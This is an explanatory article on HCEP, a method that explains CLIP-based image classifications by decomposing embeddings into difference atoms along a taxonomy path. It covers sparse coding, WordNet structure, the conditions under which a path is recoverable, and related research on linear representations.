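# Explaining image classifications by splitting embeddings into concept atoms along a taxonomy path

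## Embeddings, concept dictionaries and taxonomies

Image classification assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "fire engine". The programs that do it best are neural networks, whose intermediate results are long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. Concept-based explanation methods re-express those numbers in terms a person can name. Some of these methods take their terms from a taxonomy, a hierarchy of categories that runs from a general root down to specific classes. They explain the label "cat" by starting with "animal", then adding what makes an animal a mammal and what makes a mammal a cat. The fullest version of this approach is Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP), which Nguyen, Ding and Vidal introduced in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026).

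### From an image to a vector to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixel values. A trained network, the encoder, turns that grid into a vector of fixed length called the image's embedding. HCEP's encoder produces vectors with 768 entries. Individual entries need not have a meaning, because the information lies in the vector's direction relative to other vectors. Training moves images with similar content toward similar directions, so cat photos end up near other cat photos and far from truck photos. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

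Two simple kinds of classifier can label an image from its embedding. One form of nearest-neighbour classifier averages the embeddings of each class's training images into a reference vector, then gives a new image the label of the closest reference. A linear classifier learns a weight vector for each class, multiplies it with the embedding entry by entry, sums the products, and picks the class with the highest total. Researchers often freeze the encoder and train only this last step, which is then called a "linear probe" because it tests what the embedding contains. Both methods work well but explain very little about why an image received its label. With a 768-entry embedding, a linear classifier can show that "cat" scored higher than "dog", but none of the 768 products in each score corresponds to a visible feature such as whiskers.

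CLIP, a model from OpenAI, made embeddings much easier to connect to words. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowering it for the roughly one billion wrong pairings in the batch. The trained encoders map images and text into the same vector space.

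Because images and text share an embedding space, images can be classified without training a separate classifier. The text encoder embeds "A photo of a cat" and a similar sentence for every other class name, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues point out that this is still a linear classifier, with weights generated by the text encoder. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. For explanation, it is more useful that any phrase now has a vector in the image space, including phrases that are not class names, such as "striped" or "short muzzle".

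Image and text vectors share an embedding space but occupy separate, offset regions of it, so the vector for the word "cat" is not the average of the vectors for cat photos. This offset is called the modality gap, and *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes it as restricting the range of angles that the model uses. HCEP avoids the gap when building its category vectors by averaging image embeddings, without using the text encoder.

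### Directions as concepts

The idea that a vector can stand for a concept goes back to word embeddings, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". If this holds, adding the male-to-female direction to "king" lands near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to high-level concepts, which it holds correspond to directions in a model's representation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) formalised the hypothesis, starting from pairs with a natural contrast, like male and female. Categories in a taxonomy need a different treatment because a concept like "is an animal" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended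 the theory to such categories and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them, though in language models and not in vision models.

The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven, and people rely on it more than they test it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers using the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 two years later. A substantial fraction of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. HCEP partly does this too, citing the hypothesis in a footnote as support for its general approach. The strong version, that *every* feature a network uses is a linear direction, is false. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers can test such a claim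 only after specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset.

There is fairly good evidence that image embeddings represent differences between object categories, the relevant case for taxonomy paths, as consistent directions. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 vision encoders on ten concepts. They paired images that differed mainly in one concept and checked whether the differences between the paired embeddings pointed the same way. They detected a consistent direction in 99.1% of tests within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, but in only 52.2% of tests across kinds. In one network trained only on class labels, the direction from "two" to "three" failed to carry over in 8 of 12 pairings among digits, fingers, dots and spheres, whereas in a CLIP model it carried over in all 12. The direction from dog to horse carried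 over more easily, transferring between picture styles, such as from photo to sketch, in 99.3% of tests. These percentages count how often a shared direction beats chance, and the individual differences often do not line up closely even when it does.

A path explanation also requires an embedding to be approximately the sum of its concept vectors. Trager, Perera and colleagues studied this for phrases in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023). Combining "a blue", "a red" and "a green" with "bike" and "house" gives six phrases, which CLIP's text encoder turns into six embeddings. Each embedding is approximately the average of all six, plus a vector for the colour and a vector for the object. The vector for "green" is the average of the two green phrases' embeddings minus the overall average. With a hundred attributes and a hundred objects, 200 concept vectors are enough to approximate the embeddings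 of 10,000 combinations in this way. Because the similarity score is linear, a combination's score splits into one contribution per part, which makes a sum attractive as an explanation.

Image embeddings are only partly sums of concept vectors. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) fitted such sums to embeddings from CLIP, the closely related SigLIP, and DINO, a family of models trained on images without captions. Even after they discarded the parts of the embeddings unrelated to the tested concepts, the sums accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation, against 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The sums therefore capture some real structure, but any method that writes an embedding as a sum of concepts will leave a sizeable remainder.

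### Dictionaries and sparse codes

Concepts can't all have their own directions at right angles to one another in 768 dimensions, because there are only 768 such directions and many more concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, as *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes it, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if the directions are *nearly* at right angles and only a few concepts are active at once. Sparse coding suits this case because it represents each image with a few directions from a large set.

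Sparse coding starts with a dictionary, a matrix D whose columns are the available vectors. Each column is an atom. A code z is a list of coefficients, one per atom, and Dz is the corresponding weighted sum of atoms. Given an embedding x, the aim is to find the code that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in z, and λ is the penalty for each one. A code is sparse if nearly all its entries are zero, and its support is the set of atoms with non-zero coefficients. The residual, x − Dz, is what remains of x after subtracting the chosen atoms' contribution.

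An example with two atoms shows the effect of the penalty. Let "furry" be the vector (1, 0) and "striped" be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose an image has the embedding (1, 0.1). Coefficients of 0.925 on furry and 0.125 on striped reproduce it exactly. Furry alone, with coefficient 1, leaves the residual (0, 0.1), a squared error of 0.01. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per non-zero coefficient, the objective is 0.10 for the exact code and 0.06 for furry alone, so the minimum drops striped, which only corrected a small error. A second image at (1.6, 0.8) is furry plus striped with a coefficient of 1 on each. The best single atom leaves a squared error of 0.64, far more than the penalty for a second atom, so the minimum keeps both. Without the penalty, both images would have two non-zero coefficients, and someone reading the codes would have to guess which ones mattered.

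Guessing the code would not work with a realistic dictionary. One synthetic test of HCEP uses 3,280 atoms in 50 dimensions. With so many more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes reproduce the same embedding exactly, and most of them use a large part of the dictionary. Requiring sparsity selects a code short enough to read. Finding the best sparse code is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods use shortcuts, such as the greedy search that HCEP adapts.

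What the atoms represent is a separate choice. Earlier methods for CLIP use the text embeddings of single words or phrases, while an HCEP atom is the difference between a category's vector and that of its parent in the taxonomy. The objective penalizes every atom equally, regardless of its meaning, so if "vehicle" happens to fit the residual of a cat photo, the explanation includes "vehicle" as well as "animal". Nguyen and colleagues built HCEP to prevent this kind of inconsistency, which required a source of information about which concepts belong together.

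### WordNet

That source is usually WordNet, a lexical database of English that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Its unit is the synset, a category together with all its synonyms. Using synsets instead of words avoids an ambiguity that affected CLIP. Radford and colleagues noticed that ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, which a text encoder cannot distinguish if it is given only the word "crane". WordNet puts the two meanings in separate synsets, far apart in the hierarchy.

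The most general node is the root. The nodes with nothing below them are the leaves, which in image classification are the classes. A path is the chain of nodes from the root to a given node, such as root → animal → mammal → cat. Nguyen and colleagues use a hierarchy for ImageNet with 14 levels and up to 25 children per node.

Paths also make it possible to measure how serious a mistake is, whereas ordinary accuracy counts all mistakes equally. *Hierarchical Classification of Images by Sparse Approximation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which mistaking a dog for a cat counts as an error of 1, because their paths are nearly the same, and mistaking a dog for a stapler counts as 5.

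WordNet is not strictly a tree, because a node can have several parents. For example, "dog" sits under both "canine" and "domestic animal". A class can therefore have more than one correct path, but HCEP returns only one. To score a result, Nguyen and colleagues compare it with the closest valid path.

### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is made after training, for a model that was not trained to be explainable. The standard example is a heat map of the pixels that seem to have influenced a classifier's decision.

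A predictor is interpretable by design if it can use only human-readable intermediate quantities to make its prediction. For example, it might extract "animal", "furry" and "short muzzle" from a picture, then choose the class from those three facts alone.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the prediction. The common complaint against post-hoc methods is that their explanations can be plausible, even persuasive, without being faithful. Nguyen and colleagues present HCEP as interpretable by design. That description fits the steps after the embedding, but the CLIP encoder that produces the embedding is an opaque network.

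### Origins of the idea

In 2006, Philippe Jost, Pierre Vandergheynst and Pascal Frossard, and separately Chinh La and Minh Do, published signal-processing algorithms that use a tree to guide the search for a sparse code. Kim and colleagues applied sparse approximation to class hierarchies in 2011. They described each image by a histogram of small visual patterns and required the non-zero entries of its code to lie on paths to the root. The journal version, *Hierarchical classification of images by sparse approximation* (2013), added evidence that an image is best rebuilt from pictures of its own category. For 327 of 512 test images, no other category gave a reconstruction at least 10% better in both sparsity and accuracy. Aditya Chattopadhyay, Ryan Pilgrim and René Vidal applied sparse concept codes to CLIP embeddings in 2023. In 2024, Usha Bhalla and colleagues published SpLiCE, which describes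 a CLIP embedding by a few words from a flat vocabulary. HCEP combined tree-based sparse coding with sparse concept codes for CLIP embeddings in 2026. It cites both of the 2006 algorithms but neither paper by Kim and colleagues.

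## Writing an embedding as a sum along a taxonomy path

HCEP builds its dictionary from labelled training images and a taxonomy whose leaves are the classes. Apart from the pretrained CLIP encoder, the construction uses only averaging and subtraction. These two operations largely determine what the dictionary can express.

### Building the dictionary

Write a(i) for the vector of node i. Nguyen and colleagues compute these vectors from the bottom of the taxonomy upwards:

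1. For a leaf such as "cat", they average the CLIP image embeddings of the class's images.
2. For an inner node such as "mammal", they average the vectors of its children.
3. The root gets the zero vector.
4. Every other node then contributes one atom, its own vector minus its parent's.

Step 2 averages over children, giving each one equal weight however many classes or images lie below it. This matters because the tree is very uneven. *YOLO9000* (2016), a paper on an object detector, notes that ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. If a parent had one branch with a hundred dog breeds and another with three kinds of fox, each branch would supply half of the parent's vector.

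The root is an exception to step 2, because its vector is set to zero even though the average of its children would not be zero. The atom of each top category is therefore its full vector, so the first atom of every path contains anything that all the images have in common, including CLIP's general offset for images.

The rest of this section uses a small example with five-entry vectors. The taxonomy has two branches, root → animal → mammal → (cat or dog) and root → toy → plush cat. The numbers are chosen by hand to keep the arithmetic simple, so the inner nodes are not yet averages.

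| Node | Atom (node minus parent) | Node's vector |
|---|---|---|
| animal | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| mammal | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 2, 1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 2, 0, 1) |
| toy | (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) |
| plush cat | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 1, 1, 0) |

### The telescoping sum

Take any path from the root v₀ through v₁, v₂ and so on to a node v_L, and add up its atoms:

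[a(v₁) − a(v₀)] + [a(v₂) − a(v₁)] + … + [a(v_L) − a(v_{L−1})] = a(v_L) − a(v₀) = a(v_L)

In this telescoping sum, every vector between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The root's vector is zero, so only the final node's vector remains. Each atom on the path has a coefficient of 1, and every other atom has a coefficient of 0. For the cat, the sum is (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (4, 0, 2, 1, 0).

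This identity follows from algebra alone, so it would hold exactly even if the node vectors were random or the taxonomy grouped cats with fire engines. The sums that Trager and colleagues fitted to phrases could have failed, because a colour vector plus an object vector might not have matched the phrase. An exact sum along a path is therefore no evidence that CLIP organises its concepts as a hierarchy. Whether a search given only an image's embedding can find the right path is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the directions of the atoms.

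*YOLO9000* splits probabilities along a taxonomy path in the same way. Its detector computes the probability of "Norfolk terrier" by multiplying the probability of Norfolk terrier given terrier by that of terrier given hunting dog, and so on up to "physical object". Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per step. The detector learns to predict each factor, whereas HCEP computes its atoms once and reuses them for every image.

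### Why the atoms are differences

Using the node vectors themselves as atoms makes the sparsest explanation useless. Suppose the dictionary contains the full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "cat". The cat vector (4, 0, 2, 1, 0) then equals the single atom "cat" with coefficient 1. The error is zero, and any further atom would only add to the sparsity penalty. Nguyen and colleagues call this the trivial solution because it only repeats the label.

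With difference atoms, even the best single atom, "animal", leaves a residual of (0, 0, 2, 1, 0), a squared error of 5. Adding mammal − animal reduces the error to 1, and adding cat − mammal reduces it to 0. At a penalty of 0.3 per atom, the objective is 5.3 for the first atom alone, 1.6 for the first two and 0.9 for all three. The code now includes the general categories because leaving them out would increase the reconstruction error.

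However, the difference dictionary doesn't restrict the code to a single path. In the example, plush cat − toy equals half of mammal − animal plus all of cat − mammal, so the cat vector also equals "animal", plus half of mammal − animal, plus plush cat − toy. This code has three atoms and no error, so it scores as well as the correct path under the sparse-coding objective, although it explains a live cat partly by what sets a plush cat apart from other toys. At any penalty above 0.5, a code with two atoms scores better than both: "animal" plus 1.5 times plush cat − toy, with a squared error of 0.5. HCEP excludes such mixtures by searching only along steps from a node to one of its children.

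The subtraction also affects what an atom means. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, adding the colour white to the vector for "bear" gives "polar bear", so the atom between them represents white. In practice, the atom contains every average difference between polar bear photos and the bear node, including snow in the background, because no step in the construction separates the animal from its usual surroundings.

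### Real images

An individual photo is not the average of its class. HCEP models its embedding as

x = a(i) + ε

where a(i) is the class vector and ε is the noise, meaning everything about this photo that differs from the class average. In a November 2025 draft, Nguyen and colleagues specify Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction. Once noise is present, the coefficients that fit best are no longer exactly 1.

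Suppose a cat photo has the embedding (4.2, 0.1, 1.8, 1.3, 0.2). Fitting the three atoms of the cat path by least squares gives coefficients of 1.05 on "animal", 0.9 on mammal − animal and 1.3 on cat − mammal. The residual is (0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.2), because every atom on the path is zero in the second and fifth entries. The path is still the right one, but the coefficients of 0.9 and 1.3 indicate that this photo is slightly less typical of mammals and somewhat more cat-like than the average cat.

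The atoms of this path are at right angles to one another, so each coefficient has a simple formula. For an atom d it is

1 + ⟨d, ε⟩ / ‖d‖²

where ⟨d, ε⟩ is the inner product of the atom with the noise. Short atoms are therefore much more sensitive. Noise of 0.3 along the cat direction moves that coefficient by 0.3, because the atom has length 1. The same amount along the animal direction moves its coefficient by only 0.075, because that atom has length 4. If the atoms get shorter towards the leaves, as they do in this example, the least reliable coefficients belong to the steps that separate one class from its closest relatives. A coefficient can even become negative, because HCEP's least-squares fit puts no limit on the sign.

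A class vector is the mean of a set of image embeddings, so the noise averages to exactly zero over those images. Least-squares coefficients on a fixed path are a linear function of the embedding, so they average exactly 1 over the same images, provided the atoms on the path are linearly independent. Coefficients for individual images scatter around 1, and the average over new images may not be exactly 1.

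How widely they scatter depends on the size of the noise, which Nguyen and colleagues assume to be small. In their synthetic data, the noise has a variance of 0.00001 per entry in 50 dimensions, which gives it a typical length of about 0.02, while the construction starts from a vector of length 0.8. The assumption is harder to justify for photographs. Uselis and colleagues fitted sums of concept vectors to image embeddings, and these sums left roughly half of the variation unexplained. A photo's deviation from its class average also isn't random in the way that Gaussian noise is. For example, a cat on a sofa differs from the average cat partly in the direction of sofas, and a dictionary for ImageNet has atoms for furniture.

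### What averaging entails

Several properties of the atoms follow from step 2 alone, with no experiment required. Let a parent p have b children, so that a(p) is the sum of their vectors divided by b. Adding up the children's atoms gives

Σ [a(j) − a(p)] = Σ a(j) − b·a(p) = 0

The atoms of siblings therefore sum to zero, except at the top level, where the root is set to zero and the atoms sum to b times their average. Below the top level, the inner products of siblings' atoms with any fixed vector, including their parent's atom, also average to zero. This matters when judging whether atoms are orthogonal to their parents.

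The hand-set example breaks this rule. Keeping its three leaf vectors and computing the inner nodes as HCEP does changes every atom:

| Node | Atom set by hand | Atom from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| animal | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| mammal | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) |
| dog | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) |
| toy | (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 1, 1, 0) |
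| plush cat | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The new atoms for animal, mammal and cat still add up to (4, 0, 2, 1, 0). But the cat and dog atoms are now exact opposites, as the atoms of two siblings must be if they sum to zero. In the published pseudocode, HCEP ranks candidate atoms by the absolute value of their cosine similarity with the residual, which is always the same for two opposite vectors. Fitting the coefficients doesn't separate them either, because a cat image gets +1 on the cat atom or −1 on the dog atom, with identical residuals. If the two siblings are leaves, no later step breaks the tie, and the returned path could end in "dog" for an image that matches the cat vector perfectly. Accepting only positive coefficients would resolve the tie, because the correct sibling's atom gets the positive coefficient.

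An only child has the same vector as its parent, so its atom is zero. In the table, this happens to "mammal" and "plush cat". A zero atom contributes nothing to any reconstruction, and its cosine similarity with the residual is undefined because the formula divides by the atom's length. An implementation has to merge such a node with its parent or skip it. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) similarly removes paths in which every node has one child, because the coarse label already determines the fine one.

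Merging costs nothing in classification but does affect the explanation. Cats are mammals whether or not the dataset includes any birds, yet the dictionary has a usable "mammal" atom only if it does, or if "animal" has some other second child. More generally, an atom compares a node with its siblings:

a(j) − a(p) = ((b − 1)/b) × [a(j) − the average of the other children]

If cat and dog are the only children of mammal, cat − mammal is half the difference between cats and dogs. It leaves out what cats and dogs share, such as fur, because that is already in "mammal". If whales replaced dogs in the dataset, the same atom would contain fur and legs. Adding a class also changes its siblings' atoms and the vectors of all its ancestors below the root. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding missing classes to the taxonomy, which would require recomputing those parts of the dictionary.

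### Nodes with several parents

A small number of nodes in ImageNet's part of WordNet have more than one parent. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) counts 1,860 nodes and 1,937 parent-child links among the 1,000 classes and all their ancestors. A tree with 1,860 nodes would have 1,859 links, so 78 are extra.

The telescoping sum still holds when a concept has more than one parent. "Dog" has one vector, and the atoms along any route from the root add up to it, whether the route goes through "canine" or "domestic animal". The last step needs a separate atom for each parent, dog − canine and dog − domestic animal, because the two subtractions give different results. Sibling atoms still sum to zero under each parent.

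Both routes rebuild the dog vector perfectly, each with coefficients of 1, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one. For a real photo, the choice depends on which route happens to absorb slightly more of the noise. This is a good reason to score a recovered path against the closest valid one, as Nguyen and colleagues do. It is also a reason not to read much into the difference if the method recovers the canine route for one dog photo and the domestic animal route for another.

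Other researchers avoid the ambiguity by cutting the graph down to a tree. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* keeps each class's longest path to the root and breaks ties in favour of the path that adds the fewest new nodes, which leaves 1,816 nodes. The longest path is not always the most sensible one to show a person. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) also started from longest paths and ended up with "entity" as its root, a category that covers both abstract concepts and physical objects. This happened because WordNet connects three classes (bubble, traffic sign and traffic lights) to "sphere" and "sign", which are abstract concepts in WordNet. An explanation of a traffic light that follows such a path would begin with "abstract concept", which has little to do with the picture even though it is correct in WordNet.

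### Taxonomies from language models

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and its labels don't come from WordNet. Nguyen and colleagues had a language model write its taxonomy, a task known as taxonomy induction. They gave the model a root and the list of classes, and asked for a numbered outline (1, 1.1, 1.1.1) with as many intermediate levels as the grouping needs. Every class had to appear at the deepest level, worded exactly as in the list, and the model could invent intermediate categories but no new classes.

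HCEP credits its prompt to Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Layer*, whose main method builds the taxonomy in rounds, starting from the root. In each round, the model is asked to choose the next level's entries from a list of those still unplaced. A smaller language model, SciBERT, then checks each proposed link by filling in templates such as "X is a kind of Y". If the proposed parent is not among SciBERT's ten best candidates, the filter deletes the link and the entry returns to the list. The rounds continue until the list is empty. HCEP's printed prompt asks for the whole outline at once, with no rounds or filter, which is closer to the simpler format that Zeng and colleagues introduced as a component of their method and also tested alone.

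That simpler version, run with GPT-4 and without worked examples, had an F1 score of 54% on small pieces of WordNet with 11 to 50 entries. F1 combines the share of proposed parent-child links that were in WordNet with the share of WordNet's links that the model proposed. The score rose to 78% when all ancestor-descendant pairs were counted instead of only direct links, so many of the wrong links were at least in the right part of the tree. The layer-by-layer method with five worked examples scored 58% on direct links in WordNet and 96% on a taxonomy drawn from Wikipedia. Its scores fell as the lists grew. On two scientific taxonomies, GPT-4 had trouble keeping to the given entries when there were more than about 80, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, not counting intermediate categories.

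These figures are for models from 2023, and the task differed from HCEP's. Zeng and colleagues supplied the inner categories too and forbade new ones. In one of their examples, GPT-4 was marked wrong for inventing the category "knife" and grouping entries under it that belonged under "table knife". HCEP prompts the model to invent such categories, and "knife" would be a good step in an explanation.

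Newer results are mixed and don't cover everyday objects. *TaxoBench* (2026) analysed 1,000 model-written taxonomies of research papers and found structural imbalance in 83.4% and missing core branches in 77.5%. In software engineering, *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared two automated methods with human taxonomies on twelve quality criteria. TnT-LLM differed from the human average by only 0.018 points, while CLIMB fell 0.969 short, and the size of the gap between the methods depended on which language model generated the taxonomy. Missing branches are less of a danger for HCEP, because the prompt fixes the list of classes. Imbalance is more relevant, because the prompt explicitly asks for depth, and a model that adds levels to meet that request can easily create nodes without siblings, whose atoms are zero.

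### When the taxonomy is wrong

The sum reconstructs an embedding exactly even when the taxonomy is wrong. Suppose someone files "cat" under "toy" in the hand-set example. The atom cat − toy becomes (4, −4, 2, 1, 0), and adding it to toy's (0, 4, 0, 0, 0) still gives the cat vector. Because this atom has to cancel the toy component and add all the animal ones, its squared length is 37, compared with 1 for cat − mammal. An unusually long atom near a leaf might therefore be a warning sign of a bad taxonomy.

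Nguyen and colleagues concede that HCEP's performance "critically depends" on the quality of the hierarchy, and that a noisy one may produce incorrect explanation paths. They consider WordNet well curated but accept that the taxonomy for CIFAR-100 may contain inconsistencies or unclear relationships. For specialised fields, they point to existing hierarchies such as RadLex for radiology, DERM12345 for skin lesions and iNaturalist for species.

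Not everyone shares their confidence in WordNet. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* calls its hierarchy "noisy and inconsistent" and unsuitable for evaluating full paths on ImageNet. The paper's replacement has three levels, with 20 basic categories, 127 subordinate ones and 505 fine-grained classes. It drops very abstract nodes such as "entity" and "whole", along with almost half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. WordNet's editors classified the meanings of words, and a hierarchy that does this well can still contain many steps that no photograph could show.

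The CIFAR-100 experiments test how well the search recovers paths in a given taxonomy, though Nguyen and colleagues also cite them as a sign that model-written taxonomies are improving. Support precision and recall compare the recovered path with the true class's path in the same taxonomy that supplied the atoms, so a strange category counts as correct as long as it lies on the listed path. Judging the taxonomy itself would take a second standard, such as human ratings or a comparison between several taxonomies for the same classes, and the CIFAR-100 experiments use only one.

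For uncertain hierarchies, they suggest as future work treating the tree as a preference instead of a rule. The method would minimise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a common substitute for counting the nonzero ones, and add a penalty for codes that depart from the hierarchy. A weak penalty would give roughly the flat solution, and a strong one would approach HCEP's strict paths.

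## The geometry that makes a path recoverable

The sum along a path is exact for any vectors, so its exactness can't help a search tell the right path from a wrong one. Telling them apart depends on the angles between the vectors. Nguyen and colleagues set out geometric conditions that would make the right path identifiable, then check some of them in CLIP.

### Cones around ancestors

HCEP defines a cone around each node's vector, containing every direction within a half-angle θ of it, with one θ per level of the taxonomy. All of a node's descendants must lie inside its cone. The cones of siblings must not meet, so the angle between two siblings has to exceed the sum of their half-angles.

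The top level of the hand-set example from the previous section meets both conditions. Cat and dog, the descendants farthest from "animal", are 29° from it, and plush cat is 19° from "toy". A half-angle of 30° therefore covers both branches, and the 90° between "animal" and "toy" is more than the two half-angles combined.

Proposition 3.1 in the HCEP paper states that under these conditions the subtrees of two siblings never overlap. The proof uses the triangle inequality for angles. If a node k were a descendant of two siblings, j and j′, it would lie within θ of each, so the angle between j and j′ could be at most 2θ. But the second condition requires that angle to be more than 2θ, so no such k exists. For the same reason, a vector inside one sibling's cone is always outside the other's, so a search can descend the tree by angle.

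The proof also implies that WordNet can't satisfy the conditions exactly, because each of its few nodes with two parents forces a violation somewhere. For example, "dog" is under both "canine" and "domestic animal". The routes up from these two parents meet at a common ancestor, and the ancestor's children on the two routes are siblings that share "dog" as a descendant, which the proposition rules out.

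### How quickly the cones must shrink

Proposition 3.2 guarantees that an arrangement meeting both conditions exists if each level's half-angle is at most min(r, 1/b) times that of the level above, where b is the number of children per node and r is some number below 1/2. The bound on r keeps a node's descendants inside its cone, because the half-angles of all lower levels then add up to less than the node's own (r + r² + r³ + … is below 1). The factor 1/b makes room for siblings, because b child cones fit side by side in a flat slice through the parent's cone if each is at most 1/b as wide as the parent's.

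This rule is very hard to satisfy in a tree like WordNet, where a node can have 25 children. The table starts from 85°, the initial half-angle in Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic data. The last column uses a less strict factor of 0.4.

| Level | Half-angle at factor 1/25 | Half-angle at factor 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85° | 85° |
| 2 | 3.4° | 34° |
| 3 | 0.14° | 13.6° |
| 4 | 0.005° | 5.4° |
| 5 | 0.0002° | 2.2° |
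| 14 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ degrees | 0.0006° |

No real embedding will have cones like those in the middle column. But the rule is sufficient, not necessary, and it wastes space by placing the siblings in a flat slice. In hundreds of dimensions, they can spread out in all directions around the parent. If 25 siblings sit symmetrically at a small angle φ from their parent, any two of them are about 1.44φ apart. Each can then have a cone of almost 0.72φ, and a parent cone of 1.72φ contains them all. The shrinkage factor per level is about 0.42 instead of 0.04, and it stays above 0.41 however many siblings there are. Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic data, with three children per node, use a factor of 0.4, which is looser than the 1/3 in their proposition.

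So a high branching ratio is manageable, but depth is harder. Even at a factor of 0.4, the cones at level 14 are less than a thousandth of a degree wide.

A path can also be recoverable when the cones overlap badly. Suppose every atom in the dictionary has length 1 and is at right angles to every other atom. A class at the third level is then 55° from its top-level ancestor, while the top-level categories are only 90° apart, so their cones overlap. But the class vector has an inner product of 1 with each atom on its path and 0 with all the others, which identifies the path. This arrangement needs one dimension per atom, more than CLIP has for all of ImageNet's taxonomy, but it shows that the directions of the atoms matter as much as the cones around the nodes.

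### Right angles, simplexes and dimensions

HCEP's condition on the atoms is called hierarchical orthogonality. The difference between a child and its parent must be at right angles to the parent:

(a(child) − a(parent)) · a(parent) = 0

In the hand-set example, mammal − animal is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) and "animal" is (4, 0, 0, 0, 0), so their dot product is zero. Moving to a more specific concept adds something new without changing how much "animal" the vector contains. If the condition holds for every ancestor, not just the parent, the atoms along a path are all at right angles to one another, so fitting one step doesn't affect the others.

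Orthogonality also makes the angle between a node and its descendants grow with each step down the path. The cosine of the angle between "animal" and "cat" is the product of the cosines for the two steps, so steps of 26.6° and 12.6° combine to 29.2°. A node's cone therefore has to be wider than the angle to its children, or its grandchildren will fall outside it. The construction in Nguyen and colleagues' appendix places each child exactly at the parent's half-angle, which, taken literally, puts the grandchildren outside the cone.

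Siblings must also form a regular simplex around their parent, all equally far from the parent and equally far from one another. Two siblings sit on opposite sides of the parent, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. In HCEP's dictionary, two siblings always satisfy this because sibling atoms sum to zero. With three or more, summing to zero doesn't guarantee a regular simplex, and Nguyen and colleagues report no test of this condition in CLIP.

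These two requirements need a minimum number of dimensions. A node at depth l has l + 1 vectors on its path, counting itself and the root, and each one fixes one direction for its children. That leaves d − l − 1 of the d dimensions. A regular simplex of b siblings needs b − 1 of them. At the deepest level with children, l = L − 1, this gives Proposition 3.3:

d ≥ L + b − 1

For WordNet's depth of 14 and maximum branching of 25, the minimum is 38 dimensions, and CLIP has 768. The bound is easy to meet because it covers only a single path and one set of siblings. It does not guarantee that two thousand nodes fit with large enough angles between them.

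### The argument from language models

Hierarchical orthogonality comes from Park et al.'s work on categories in language models. They start from the idea that adding the vector for "animal" to a model's internal state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. Otherwise, the vector would mix "animal" with something more specific.

In the last layer of a language model, this requirement means that adding the "animal" vector must not change the odds of "cat" against "dog". Adding a vector changes the log-odds of one word against another by its inner product with the difference between the two words' vectors, so here that inner product must be zero. Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the "animal" vector, and differences between kinds of animal must be at right angles to it. Park et al. prove this for an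 idealised model, after a transformation called whitening, which rescales the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

They tested the theory on Google's Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so the odds for a particular reptile and mammal often shifted by a factor of three or more, in either direction.

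Separate vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in similar directions and are hard to disentangle. Park et al. therefore proposed using "animal", mammal − animal and bird − animal instead, which is essentially what HCEP's dictionary contains.

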